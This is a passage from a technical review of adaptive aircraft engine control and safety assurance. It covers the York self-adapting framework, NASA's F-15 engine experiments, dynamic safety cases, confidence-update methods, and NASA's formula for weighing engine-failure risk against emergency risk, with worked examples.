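The discriminator is also a weak safeguard against errors in the model if the search uses the same model. An optimiser maximising thrust will tend to find candidates for which the model overestimates the surge margin, and the discriminator would then accept them because it relies on the same overestimate. An independent check would need a separate model or a direct sign of approaching surge. Kurd and colleagues instead want engineers to argue, from analysis and tests, that the model is accurate enough. This is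 difficult for the conditions that matter most, because there is little data from engines run with failing blades and hardly any surge margin.

Sensors can similarly give the system wrong information. A one-degree change in outside air temperature can alter temperatures inside the engine by several tens of degrees, so a small error in the inlet reading may matter a great deal. A faulty reading could also cause the learning modules to adjust a correct model to fit wrong data. If a false collision warning reached all of an airliner's engines, it could reduce their surge margins simultaneously.

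### Search time and conflicting risks

The discriminator has to run the model for every candidate, which Kurd and colleagues admit can be slow. If the genetic algorithm keeps 50 candidates and improves them over 20 generations, it needs 1,000 tests. If each test simulates 5 seconds of engine running, a model that runs 100 times faster than the engine would take 50 seconds to complete them all. With a good starting point from the catalogue, two generations might be enough, and the search would take 5 seconds. The framework is therefore faster in situations that someone has foreseen than in unforeseen ones, for which a fixed design is also least prepared.

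If no candidate passes in time, another component has to take over. Kurd and colleagues hand policies that the system cannot fulfil in time to a governing component such as the FADEC, but they do not specify what it should do. The obvious choice is to keep the old rules, but in a near-collision that means less thrust.

Priorities also don't give clear guidance when several risks are high. An aircraft might be about to hit another while its engine blades are at 2,000 °C, a temperature at which Kurd and colleagues say the risk of imminent failure is high. Full thrust could avoid the collision or destroy the engine before the manoeuvre is complete. To rank the two risks, the system needs estimates of each accident's probability and severity. Kurd and colleagues refer to methods for detecting and resolving conflicts between safety policies, but do not work through such a case. NASA researchers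 later quantified the trade-off.

### Earlier flights and later work

NASA had already flown parts of this framework on F-15 fighters. The F-15's engines normally keep a large surge margin for steep manoeuvres, which disturb the air entering the inlet. *Integrated Flight Propulsion Control Research Results* (Stewart, 1992) describes a system that predicted the aircraft's angle to the airflow and used some of that margin for thrust when the air was smooth. Thrust at one power setting rose by about 8 per cent at 10,000 feet and 10.5 per cent at 30,000 feet. Engineers had calculated the trade-off between thrust and surge margin in advance for a normal engine.

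Its successor calculated the trade-off in flight. A Kalman filter estimated five ways the engine differed from a normal one, such as lower turbine efficiency, and corrected an onboard model. An optimiser then used the model to find the best settings for the inlet, vanes, nozzle and fuel. Thrust rose by up to 15 per cent on an overhauled engine and 9 per cent on a worn one. In a mode that held thrust constant to extend the engine's life, the turbine ran more than 160 °F (about 90 °C) cooler, and Stewart attributes more than 60 °F of that to correcting the model. So an engine computer could update a model and optimise with it almost two decades before the York proposal. But each mode had one fixed aim, and the optimiser made a series of small linear calculations, which are much faster than a genetic search.

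In 1997 another F-15 flew with a surge margin requirement that changed from moment to moment. *High Stability Engine Control (HISTEC)* (DeLaat, Southwick and colleagues, 1998) describes the system, which used pressure sensors at the engine's face to estimate how uneven the incoming air was. It then calculated the resulting loss of surge margin onboard and adjusted the engine to compensate. The system also used flight control data to anticipate hard manoeuvres. For the first seven flights it made its calculations without acting on them, and the engineers checked the results before letting it control the engine for four more. DeLaat and colleagues had worked out beforehand how each kind of disturbance affects the margin, so the computer did not have to search for a solution or prioritise risks. Kurd and colleagues' proposal adds both tasks, which makes it harder to assure.

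Kurd, Kelly and colleagues (2009) returned to the subject at a London conference in October. *Towards establishing a self-management architecture for dynamic risk management* restates the problem of bounds that become invalid in flight, and adds that the goals of the safety argument can shape the design of the architecture. Engineers would then choose the system's parts according to what they must later show about the system. In their September paper, the team had listed the main remaining work as assuring the automatic generation of policies, building the high-fidelity model, and dividing the problem among several cooperating programs.

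Two papers by other researchers took up the idea of relaxing engine limits in 2011. *Incorporating Risk into Control Design for Emergency Operation of Turbo-Fan Engines* (Weiss, Kolmanovsky and Merrill) proposed a controller for emergencies during take-off and landing. The controller uses a risk function to relax the limits on thrust response according to the condition of the individual engine. *A Risk Management Architecture for Emergency Integrated Aircraft Control* (McGlynn, Litt and colleagues) described a NASA scheme for running engines beyond their normal limits when the aircraft is in danger.

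Calinescu and Kelly later helped to build working software that checks its own changes, though not for engines. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, called ENTRUST, and its trials on an unmanned underwater vehicle and a currency-trading system. Engineers verify the controller and write part of the safety case before deployment. After each change in conditions, the software uses a model to find a configuration that meets the requirements, and adds the evidence to the safety case automatically. For every 10 metres it travels, the underwater vehicle must take at least 20 accurate measurements, and its sensors must use no more than 120 joules. When a sensor slows down, the controller has two seconds to find a new combination of speed and sensors. If the controller fails to find one, the vehicle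 stops and waits.

An aircraft engine cannot stop and wait, especially during a near-collision. Calinescu and colleagues also assume that the requirements are correct and keep them fixed while the configuration changes. In the York framework the requirements change too, so someone would have to justify both the new controller settings and the decision to accept a smaller surge margin.

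## The safety argument for letting a controller adapt

To get an adaptive controller approved, its makers would have to show that the engine stays acceptably safe after the controller changes its own rules. In defence, nuclear power and air traffic control, developers often use a safety case to show that a system is acceptably safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument backed by a rigorous body of evidence. Kurd and colleagues outlined the top levels of one for their framework. They thought good test performance alone was not enough for certification, so their argument also has to explain why the design controls risk.

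### Goals, contexts and evidence

They drew the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram in which each box holds one statement. A small argument about SCANN, York's earlier neural controller, needs three boxes:

- a goal, which is the claim: "The rule for low speeds never sets the vanes below 25.3°";
- a context, which says where the claim applies: "Core speed is between 19.9 and 77 per cent";
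- a solution, which is the evidence: "Analysis shows that the learning algorithm discards any update below 25.3°".

A solid-headed arrow runs from the goal to the solution, and a hollow-headed one runs to the context. The goal has no support if the analysis is wrong. If the context is false, perhaps because of a faulty speed reading, the engine may be unprotected even though the goal is true.

Larger arguments break a goal into smaller ones. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a heating system whose software should be safe at all times. A strategy box records that the argument treats the control function and the monitoring function separately. The three smaller goals are that control is safe, supported by simulation; that monitoring is safe, supported by testing; and that the two functions are independent, supported by formal proof. The third goal is needed because evidence about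 each function separately would not rule out a single fault that disables both.

GSN also has symbols for unfinished work. A diamond marks a goal that engineers have not yet supported, and a triangle marks a box with a blank that they will fill in later.

### The five claims of the York argument

The top goal of the York argument is that an adaptive system manages risk sufficiently in unexpected operating conditions. One context box requires a complete list of the engine's hazards, which engineers would compile before flight by conventional methods. Another leaves the meaning of "sufficiently" to the wider safety case for the aircraft. The argument also assumes that the engine's state keeps changing while the system works. Five claims then support the top goal:

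1. The system determines the current and predicted risk from the known hazards.
2. It can find a controller configuration that reduces the risk without adding unnecessary new risks.
3. It finds this configuration in time.
4. The controllers comply with the configuration.
5. The context for which engineers made the argument still applies.

Kurd and colleagues don't list all the evidence that each claim needs, but much of it follows from how the framework makes its plans.

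To support the claim about risk, engineers can test the sensors before flight and compare the engine model with real engines, including worn ones. They can check only in flight whether the model matches this engine today. The claim would fail if readings were faulty or delayed, or if the model omitted an important cause-and-effect relation. Predicted risk is harder to support than current risk because a forecast of, for example, blade temperature ten seconds ahead can't be checked until those ten seconds have passed, and by then the system has already acted on it.

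The claim that a safe configuration can be found is the hardest to establish in advance. Engineers could simulate many kinds of damage and record how often the search succeeds, but the simulations would cover only a sample of the possible damage, and a badly damaged engine may have no safe configuration. In flight, the evidence for a particular configuration is the model's prediction that it will work. The claim would fail if that prediction or the ranking of the risks were wrong. Kurd and colleagues accept a configuration that overheats the blades or overspeeds a shaft if these risks have lower priority than a collision, so whether a new risk counts as unnecessary depends on the priorities.

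Engineers could show that the search is fast enough by timing it on the flight computer before certification. Kurd and colleagues rely on the catalogue of stored scenarios, which should make a solution available in time if one of the scenarios is close enough to the actual situation. They don't define "close enough", and the claim would fail in a situation unlike any in the catalogue. Timing the search in flight would show only whether the current search is fast enough.

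The claim that the controller stays within its bounds is the easiest to support before flight, since it depends little on the engine's condition. SCANN compares every update with its bounds, and engineers could prove that this check works for any bounds the framework might supply. The claim is weakest during a handover, when the smoothing functions that prevent a jump in the output may briefly keep it outside the new bounds. The claim can therefore hold only after the transition, which needs separate limits.

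For the last claim, engineers can define before flight which conditions the argument covers, but only monitoring in flight can show that the engine is still within them. Kurd and colleagues write only one sentence about this claim, although a condition outside the definition would undermine all the other claims.

The evidence for the first three claims also comes largely from the same engine model, so one error in that model could make the system underestimate the risk, choose a bad configuration and overestimate the time available. None of York's five claims is about independence, whereas the heating-system argument has a separate goal for it.

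### Unexpected and unknown conditions

Kurd and colleagues restrict the argument to conditions that are unexpected but not unknown. For example, severely overheated turbine blades are unexpected because regular maintenance should prevent them, but safety analysts can think of them beforehand. The argument gives no assurance about unknown conditions, which no analyst has thought of.

Adapting in flight is still useful under this restriction because foreseeing a type of damage is much easier than designing a fixed response to it. A fixed response would need the right limits for every degree of damage, at every altitude and in combination with other faults. Kurd and colleagues think that working these out in advance may be infeasible for complex systems. The framework would instead leave the detailed response until those details are known.

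They are less strict about the boundary elsewhere in the paper. Their catalogue of scenarios includes "unknown" conditions for which the system has generated its own solutions. The system might well cope with some of these. For example, if an unforeseen fault reduced the surge margin, the system could respond to the smaller margin without identifying the cause. Surge would still be a known hazard, but engineers would have no pre-flight evidence that the model remained accurate with such a fault.

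The system would also have to detect that it had left the conditions it was approved for. This is simple if a reading is outside the ranges engineers considered. A new fault that produces the same readings as a familiar one is more dangerous, because the system would apply the remedy for the familiar fault.

Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at York, doubts that many accidents are complete surprises. In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli argues that information about the danger usually exists but is hard to find, complicated to analyse or treated as a low priority. If so, analysts could turn many unknown conditions into unexpected ones by looking harder and continuing to look after the engine enters service.

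### Safety cases that change in operation

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes a safety case that engineers and software keep up to date while the system operates. A conventional safety case depends on a particular design, environment, list of hazards and set of risk estimates, all of which can change. Habli illustrates the gap between documents and practice with pages from a Boeing 757 handbook, first as printed and then with pilots' annotations. The inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod warned that such gaps can lead to a culture of "paper safety".

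Engineers maintain a dynamic safety case through a cycle of four activities. They identify weak points in the argument and find measurable quantities relevant to them, monitor those quantities, analyse what the data imply for confidence in each claim, and respond by changing the system, the argument or both. Hawkins and Ryan (2023) likewise derive what to monitor from the safety case, because engineers otherwise tend to rely on their own judgement or whatever data are available.

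Habli gives two example rules for responding. In the first, if air traffic becomes denser than the argument assumed, software removes the parts of the argument that relied on that assumption. In the second, if confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence. The second rule leaves the judgement to a person, but it is far too slow for a near-collision.

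ENTRUST, a method that Calinescu and colleagues tried on a simulated underwater vehicle, completes the safety argument automatically. Engineers finish one branch before deployment by proving that the vehicle's failsafe stop always works. They leave blanks in the branches on measurements, energy and cost, because the evidence for those depends on how fast the sensors are working at the time.

In one trial, the third of the vehicle's three sensors slowed from four measurements a second to one. Without a change in configuration, the vehicle would have taken only 13 accurate measurements every 10 metres, when it needed 20. The software used a model to check 147 combinations of speed and active sensors, and discarded those that broke a requirement. From the rest it chose the one with the lowest weighted sum of energy use and travel time. It switched the first sensor on and the third off, and raised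 the speed from 2.8 to 3.2 metres per second. It then added the new configuration to the argument as context and the results of the check as evidence.

Because the software checks every combination, it can determine whether any of them meets the requirements, at least according to the model. The York search would only sample the possibilities, so a failed search would not prove that no solution exists. ENTRUST's checks took less than 1.5 seconds for the three-sensor vehicle, but the time grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Calinescu and colleagues consider their implementation suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. Chipperfield and colleagues' fuzzy engine controller had ten scaling factors, among other settings. Trying just three values for each factor would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 configurations.

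Recent work describes dynamic safety cases as promising but immature. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, apply the idea to robots that work alongside people and report that practical applications are still scarce. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that methods for updating safety arguments during operation generally make little use of design-stage verification results. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that operational data can overwhelm the people and tools that process it, and that there are no common standards for revising arguments automatically. An engine would produce a lot of such data, since a controller that repeats its calculation every 0.015 seconds does so 240,000 times an hour.

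### How one temperature reading would change the argument

Suppose the engine model predicts an exhaust temperature of 780 °C and the sensor shows 805 °C. The higher temperature goes into the estimate of risk, since a hotter engine may have less time before its blades fail. This is normal operation and doesn't change the safety argument. But the 25-degree discrepancy is evidence against the model's accuracy, which the argument uses to support York's claim about determining risk. A dynamic safety case would update that part of the argument.

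Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, provide a way to calculate the update. They developed it for driver-assistance software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. Each claim has a degree of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. After *r* observations that support the claim and *s* that contradict it, these are:

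b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In an invented engine example, the model counts as accurate if its prediction is within 10 degrees of the measured temperature. It passed 98 of 100 comparisons before flight, so belief starts at 98/102, or 0.961. In flight, the system makes comparisons in groups of ten. The first group contains no failures, which raises belief slightly to 108/112, or 0.964. In the second group, three comparisons fail, including the one at 805 °C. Simple counting would hardly register this:

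(98 + 10 + 7) / (120 + 2) = 0.943

Herd and colleagues therefore add an immediate penalty. The method moves part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from the latest group alone. Here that is 3/12, or 0.25. If the method moves exactly this share, the result is:

0.943 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.707

One bad group reduces belief from 0.964 to 0.707, and the next good group raises it only to 0.729. Belief would return to 0.9 after 24 groups without a failure. Herd and colleagues chose this asymmetry because a violation may require prompt action, whereas a short period without one is only weak evidence of safety.

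The change then spreads to other claims. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls this a "ripple effect", in which one change to a safety case makes many others necessary. Confidence should fall in the predicted risk and in any configuration the system tested on the same model. The proof that SCANN obeys its bounds is unaffected. If engineers had allowed the system to reduce the surge margin only while belief in the model was at least 0.9, it would now have to keep the normal margin.

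The method assumes that the groups of observations are independent, which limits its use on an engine. If the system made a comparison in every control cycle, 24 groups would take only 3.6 seconds. Confidence would return to 0.9 because the model had been right 240 times about nearly the same engine state, which is much weaker evidence than being right in 240 different states. Engineers would have to space out the comparisons or count only those from different conditions.

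The calculation also cannot distinguish model error from sensor error. Herd and colleagues tested their method in a simulator, where the true position of every cone was available. In an engine, exhaust temperature can be measured but surge margin cannot. Measurements could therefore directly test the framework's temperature predictions, but not its predictions of the margin that it would reduce in an emergency.

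### Independent review

Safety engineering normally relies on someone other than the designer to examine the safety argument. In the York framework, the engine model used to make a plan would also provide the evidence for the revised argument, and nobody would see the revision before it took effect.

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) mentions a more basic objection from the traditional view of safety cases. On that view, if an argument needs updating once the system is in operation, it was invalid to begin with, and the regulator should not have accepted it.

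The standard of safety can also slip gradually. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, warn that trading safety for performance according to the situation can lead to "practical drift". Operators relax one safeguard after another, and because no accident follows, they don't notice that the risk has risen. In their example, an aircraft taxis by itself using a neural network that finds the centreline. A safeguard should disengage the network when its position estimate is wrong. It worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, an estimated reliability of 75 per cent. Operators then allow the network to stay engaged for longer so that aircraft clear the runway sooner, and the safeguard fails in 4 of the next 10 taxi operations. The new estimate is:

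(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71.4%

The failures also imply that the runway markings are obscured more often than expected. Together, the two changes raise the estimated probability of running off the side of the runway by 49 per cent, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 taxi operations, although the official risk category is still "low". When the operators also accept larger deviations from the centreline and later emergency braking, the estimate reaches 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the original, and there might still have been no accident to alert anyone.

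The York proposal differs because it reduces surge margins to avoid a greater danger, not to save time. But its catalogue would store solutions that had worked, so a few emergencies survived at a 1 per cent margin could make that margin look safer than it is. Denney and Pai insist that engineers keep counting failures against the original requirement after operators have relaxed it. On an engine, the system would record every period below the normal 6.6 per cent margin as a departure from the approved standard, even when its current policy allowed the lower margin.

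The main reply to the objection about independence is that reviewers can approve the rules for revision in advance. In ENTRUST, they can examine the structure of the argument, the proof that the vehicle will stop, and the method for filling in the argument's blanks. The software cannot change the requirements or remove a goal. It stores each version of the argument so auditors can examine it later, and people can approve major changes beforehand if there is time. Schneider and colleagues similarly prepare safety arguments with several variants for vehicles driving in a platoon, and leave only the final step of certification until the vehicles are operating.

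A conditional argument can state from the start what follows if the model is accurate and what follows if it is not. A new reading then determines which case applies, and the argument as a whole remains valid. This also answers the objection that an argument that needs updating was never valid.

Even the safety limits can change within an approved range. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) describes a monitor that overrides an AI controller's actions when they could become unsafe. Engineers define every safety requirement the monitor might have to enforce and do most of the computation beforehand. When the actual requirement becomes clear in operation, such as when a robot finds a new obstacle, the monitor adapts quickly without repeating the full computation. For an engine, reviewers could approve a range of surge margins from 1 to 6.6 per cent and specify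 when each is allowed.

Advance approval is less reassuring when the rules leave more decisions to the system. York's policy generator would rank the risks and set the objectives itself. Reviewers could approve the principle that the greatest risk comes first without knowing what the system would do when a collision and a blade failure are both likely. If they insisted on examining each combination of risks, the design would become a set of fixed modes and lose much of the flexibility that Kurd and colleagues wanted. The system can also apply approved rules to wrong information, so requiring 0.9 belief in the model protects the engine only if that number is meaningful.

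Denney, Menzies and Pai distinguish updates during a mission from updates between missions, which suggests a way to divide the work between the system and engineers. In flight, the system would choose only among responses that reviewers had already approved. After landing, engineers would use the records to decide whether to change the rules or add a new solution to the catalogue, which the York framework would do by itself. They could also ground the aircraft if the estimated risk had risen above its target.

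## NASA's calculation of engine risk against aircraft risk

The York framework left open how to choose when a collision and an engine failure are both likely. In 2011, McGlynn and colleagues at NASA proposed that the aircraft's computers estimate the probability that the engine will fail if they push it past its normal limits, and the probability that the aircraft will be lost even if the engine keeps working. The computers would then choose the engine setting that gives the best chance of survival.

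The work grew out of accidents in which crews needed more performance than their engines could provide. On United Airlines flight 232 in 1989, a fan disc in the DC-10's tail engine broke up and cut all three hydraulic lines. The pilots steered with the two remaining engines, but 111 of the 296 people on board died in the crash landing. In 2006, the crew of Comair flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky, mistakenly tried to take off from a runway that was too short, and 49 people died. Litt, Sharp and Guo (2010), in *A Risk Assessment Architecture for Enhanced Engine Operation*, suggest that engines that responded faster or produced more thrust could have prevented both accidents.

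### Faster response and extra thrust

Enhanced engine operation, NASA's term for running an engine beyond its normal limits, has two modes. Overthrust gives more than the normal maximum thrust, for example to lift an aircraft over an obstacle on the runway. Faster response shortens the delay between a throttle command and the change in thrust, which matters when the crew has to steer with the engines.

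Steering with the engines is difficult because of the Dutch roll, a motion in which the aircraft yaws and rolls back and forth. Normally the vertical tail and an automatic rudder control damp it. If both are damaged, running one engine harder than the other can still turn the aircraft. But each swing lasts only seconds and the engines also take seconds to respond, so a correction can arrive late enough to make the next swing larger.

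Csank, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Implementation of Enhanced Propulsion Control Modes for Emergency Flight Operation*, built both modes into the C-MAPSS40k engine simulation. For faster response they made three changes:

- They increased the integral gain of the throttle controller by up to 1.6 times, which speeds up small changes in thrust.
- They raised the acceleration limit, which speeds up large changes but reduces the surge margin.
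- They made the shafts turn faster at idle, and adjusted the vanes and the air drawn off for the cabin to keep the thrust low. The shafts then have less far to accelerate.

To allow overthrust, NASA extended the table of target pressure ratios to 120 per cent of maximum power and let the system loosen the limits that would stop the engine from reaching those targets. NASA also added a limit on exhaust temperature, because a hot turbine can make the risk unacceptable even when the engine stays within its other limits.

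Engineers design and tune these modes before flight. In the air, the system decides only which mode to use and how far to relax the limits. This is a much smaller change than searching for new control rules, as the York framework does.

### The exchange between flight and engine controllers

In McGlynn and colleagues' scheme, the engine controller stores a curve that relates the risk of engine failure to the engine's capability, meaning its thrust or speed of response. The flight controller has a curve that relates the same capability to the risk from the emergency. When an emergency begins, the flight controller requests the engine's curve, combines it with its own, finds the capability with the lowest total risk and sends the corresponding command. It can repeat the process as circumstances change.

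Csank and colleagues programmed the engine's side of the calculation. They assumed that the flight controller had already chosen an acceptable engine risk, and supplied it as an input with the type of enhancement and the flight condition. The flight controller must also specify whether the enhancement will last up to 15, 45 or 90 minutes. Fifteen minutes is enough for a take-off and the start of the climb, while 90 is their worst-case estimate for reaching an airport in the continental United States. The engine controller then looks up its new limits in tables, because calculating them would take too long in an emergency.

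In one run, a badly worn engine took off from Denver. With an acceptable risk of 5 per cent, it exceeded only its normal temperature limit. At 10 per cent or more, it gave more thrust but also exceeded its limit on fan speed.

### The total-risk formula

The aircraft survives only if the engine performs as required and the crew also copes with the emergency. McGlynn and colleagues multiply the probabilities of these two successes and subtract the result from 1:

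R_total = 1 − (1 − R_engine) × (1 − R_situation)

R_engine is the probability that the engine cannot do what the flight controller requests. R_situation, the situational risk, is the probability of losing the aircraft given the emergency and an assumed engine performance. Pushing the engine harder increases the engine risk and reduces the situational risk. With invented situational risks, the calculation might look like this:

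| Engine risk | Situational risk | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 1 − 1.00 × 0.60 | 40.0% |
| 5% | 24% | 1 − 0.95 × 0.76 | 27.8% |
| 10% | 12% | 1 − 0.90 × 0.88 | 20.8% |
| 15% | 4% | 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 | 18.4% |
| 25% | 1% | 1 − 0.75 × 0.99 | 25.8% |

The best choice is an engine risk of 15 per cent. Raising the risk from 10 to 15 per cent reduces the engine's chance of success by about 6 per cent, from 0.90 to 0.85, but improves the chance of coping with the emergency by 9 per cent, from 0.88 to 0.96. Raising it further to 25 per cent would reduce the engine's chance of success by another 12 per cent and improve the chance of coping with the emergency by only 3 per cent.

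### Estimating the engine's risk

For faster response, the main danger is a surge in the high-pressure compressor. Litt and colleagues start from a textbook example in which the compressor needs a surge margin of 24.4 per cent when running steadily. Of this, 12 points allow for the temporary drop during acceleration, 6 for wear, and 2 for disturbed inlet air and the effects of altitude. The remaining 4.4 points cover random differences between engines and between actuators. Since these are unlikely all to be at their worst in one engine, engineers combine them as the root of the sum of squares:

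√(1.5² + 4.0² + 1.0²) = 4.4

Suppose the system estimates that wear has used only 2 of its 6 points, and that this estimate could be wrong by 1 point. The random part grows to √(1.5² + 4.0² + 1.0² + 1.0²) = 4.5, but 4 points of the wear allowance are unused. The engine can use about 3.9 more points for acceleration without exceeding the risk its designers accepted.

Further gains do add risk. The random allowance covers three standard deviations, and almost every engine will stay within that range. If the flight controller allows a 3 per cent risk, two standard deviations are enough, and the allowance shrinks from 4.5 to 3.0 points.

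For overthrust, the danger is that a turbine blade or a disc breaks. Identical parts fail at different times, which Litt and colleagues describe with a Weibull distribution:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/α)^β)

F(t) is the probability that a part has failed by time t. The constant α sets the typical life, which heat and speed shorten, and β sets how much lives vary between parts. The risks of many parts combine in the same way as the two risks in the total-risk formula. If each of 100 blades has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking during the emergency, the chance that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 per cent.

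Csank, May and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Modified Control Limits on the Performance of a Generic Commercial Aircraft Engine*, compared the risk of producing the same thrust in Denver, at 5,431 feet, and Las Vegas, at 2,181 feet. At 120 per cent power, the risk was more than ten times higher in Denver, and a hot day raised it at least tenfold at either airport. The engine has to run faster and hotter to get the same thrust from thin or warm air. Wear made less difference than altitude or temperature.

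### Situational risk with a damaged tail

To estimate the chance of landing with a damaged tail, McGlynn and colleagues describe the Dutch roll with two numbers. The natural frequency ω, in radians per second, measures how quickly the aircraft swings, and the damping ratio ζ measures how quickly the swings die away. A US military handbook treats the handling of a transport aircraft on landing as acceptable if it meets three conditions:

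ζ ≥ 0.02, ω ≥ 0.4 and ζω ≥ 0.05

McGlynn and colleagues assume no risk if an aircraft meets all three, and certain loss if its damping or frequency is zero. In between they interpolate:

| Damping ratio | Frequency (rad/s) | Further condition | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.02 | At least 0.4 | ζω at least 0.05 | 0 |
| Zero or negative | Any | None | 1 |
| At least 0.125 | Below 0.4 | None | 1 − ω/0.4 |
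| Between 0 and 0.02 | At least 2.5 | None | 1 − ζ/0.02 |
| Between 0 and 0.125 | Below 2.5 | ζω below 0.05 | 1 − ζω/0.05 |

The last row corrects an apparent misprint. The original applies this row only to damping below 0.02 and frequency below 0.4, which leaves many combinations without a risk value. McGlynn and colleagues also state that the function is continuous, which requires limits of 0.05/0.4 = 0.125 and 0.05/0.02 = 2.5.

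An aircraft with a damping ratio of 0.05 and a frequency of 0.5 falls into the gap. With the corrected limits, its risk is:

1 − (0.05 × 0.5)/0.05 = 0.5

This aircraft takes about 12.6 seconds to swing from one side to the other and back, and each swing is 27 per cent smaller than the last. The function gives it an even chance of landing safely. If the damping ratio were 0.1, each swing would be 47 per cent smaller than the last and the risk would be zero.

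### The two simulations

In the first simulation, the aircraft had lost 45 per cent of the effective area of its vertical tail. McGlynn and colleagues calculated how well the engines could damp the Dutch roll at five levels of engine risk (0, 5, 10, 15 and 25 per cent) and converted each result into a situational risk. Total risk was lowest at an engine risk of 15 per cent.

Total risk can never be lower than engine risk, so this aircraft still had at least a 15 per cent chance of being lost. The chance must have been higher with the engines operating normally, or the system would not have changed their operation.

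The second emergency was an obstacle on the runway. If a sensor can measure the obstacle's distance and height, a take-off model can predict whether the aircraft will clear it, but the prediction is uncertain. McGlynn and colleagues illustrated this with 100,000 simulated take-offs in which thrust and weight varied at random, each with a standard deviation of 1 per cent. The aircraft hit the obstacle in 3.2 per cent of them.

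They then used the same method to choose an overthrust setting. The optimum was again an engine risk of 15 per cent, which gave a better than 95 per cent chance of clearing the obstacle. Total risk was therefore less than:

1 − 0.85 × 0.95 = 19.25%

This is not comparable with the 3.2 per cent, which counts collisions but not engine failures. If 3.2 per cent were the risk of collision at normal thrust, the pilot should keep normal thrust, because an engine risk of 15 per cent would make the total risk at least nearly five times as high.

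Both emergencies gave 15 per cent, but this is not evidence that the level is generally correct. Each simulation covered only five levels, and in the tail case the true minimum could be anywhere between 10 and 25 per cent.

The collision rate is also sensitive to the assumed uncertainty. If the clearance follows a normal distribution, a rate of 3.2 per cent means the average take-off clears the obstacle by 1.85 standard deviations. Doubling the standard deviations of thrust and weight from 1 to 2 per cent would reduce this margin to about 0.93 standard deviations, and about 18 per cent of take-offs would end in a collision.

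### Weaknesses of the calculation

McGlynn and colleagues treat the two risks as independent. The multiplication does not strictly require independence if the situational risk is the chance of losing an aircraft whose engine works, but the engine's curve must then apply to the emergency the aircraft is in. An aircraft with a damaged tail may fly partly sideways, which disturbs the air entering the engines and reduces their surge margin. If this doubled an engine risk of 15 per cent, and the situational risk was 5 per cent, the total risk would be 33.5 per cent (1 − 0.70 × 0.95) instead of 19.25 per cent.

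Aircraft risk also depends on the number of engines. If an aircraft needs both its engines and each has a 15 per cent risk of failing, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.85², or 27.75 per cent. The scheme can handle this because it allows a separate risk curve and command for each engine, but neither simulation shows it doing so.

Risk normally combines probability with consequence, but this formula only distinguishes success from failure. It counts a brief surge the same as a burst disc, although a burst disc can disable the whole aircraft, as on flight 232. McGlynn and colleagues justify this by saying that even a mild surge could be disastrous at a critical moment, but they also recognise that there are degrees of success. On flight 232, 185 people survived a landing that destroyed the aircraft, and the formula has no value between success and failure for such an outcome.

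The scheme of Csank and colleagues also does not account for when a failure occurs. Its shortest period is 15 minutes, but an aircraft avoiding an obstacle clears it within seconds. A blade that breaks ten minutes later is dangerous but cannot cause the collision. Counting that failure in full overstates the risk of overthrust, and the system may then withhold thrust that would have saved the aircraft. Csank and colleagues overstate the risk further by rounding engine risk up to the next level in their tables. They call the rounding conservative, which is true for the engine but not necessarily for the aircraft.

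For the damaged tail, the result depends heavily on the straight-line interpolation. If faster engines raise the damping ratio in the earlier example from 0.05 to 0.08, the situational risk given by the formula falls from 50 to 20 per cent. Accepting an engine risk of 15 per cent then reduces the total risk from 50 to 32 per cent. But pilots may be better at landing such an aircraft than the straight line implies. If the true situational risks were 12 per cent before and 1 per cent after, accepting the same engine risk would increase the total from 12 to 16 per cent.

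McGlynn and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The studies behind the military handbook focused on the limits of acceptable handling in routine flight and hardly examined aircraft so damaged that a crash was likely. McGlynn and colleagues suggest having pilots attempt many simulated landings with different damping and frequency, so that researchers can count how many are survivable, but the results would be valid only for the cases tested. Turbulence, the pilot's skill and the airport's landing aids also affect the chance of survival, and real emergencies of this kind are too rare and too different from one another to provide the data.

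The calculation also compares engine settings only with each other, so it is relevant only after someone has ruled out braking. *Application and Evaluation of Control Modes for Risk-Based Engine Performance Enhancements*, a later paper by Liu, Litt and colleagues, simulated an aircraft that met an obstacle at 60 knots during take-off. Overthrust could shorten the take-off by more than 250 feet, but the aircraft still needed at least 2,200 feet to climb clear and might have been able to stop in that distance.

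### The pilot's role

Csank and colleagues give that decision to the pilot, who presses an emergency switch if stopping or turning is impossible. The flight controller then determines how much engine risk to accept. McGlynn and colleagues also want the system to be largely under the pilot's control, and suggest that it could take the pilot's judgement into account, as an experienced pilot might be more confident of landing in turbulence. McGlynn and colleagues would let the system act by itself only if it had a very reliable risk estimator and could correct dangerous handling at minimal risk to the engine.

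Pilot tests show why the handling numbers are not enough. In *Flight Simulator Evaluation of Enhanced Propulsion Control Modes for Emergency Operation*, Litt, Sowers and colleagues (2012) jammed the rudder of a simulated four-engine airliner and had a computer use the engines to damp the Dutch roll. Faster engine response made no noticeable difference at 5,000 feet, but at 20,000 feet it damped the Dutch roll much better than normal engine response did.

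In the landing tests, the pilot did not know which mode was active. Automatic damping with the faster engines always gave the smallest swings, but the pilot seemed least comfortable with it. He or she preferred to fly without automatic damping because the aircraft's reactions were easier to anticipate. A risk function based on damping and frequency would assign the lowest risk to the combination the pilot liked least.

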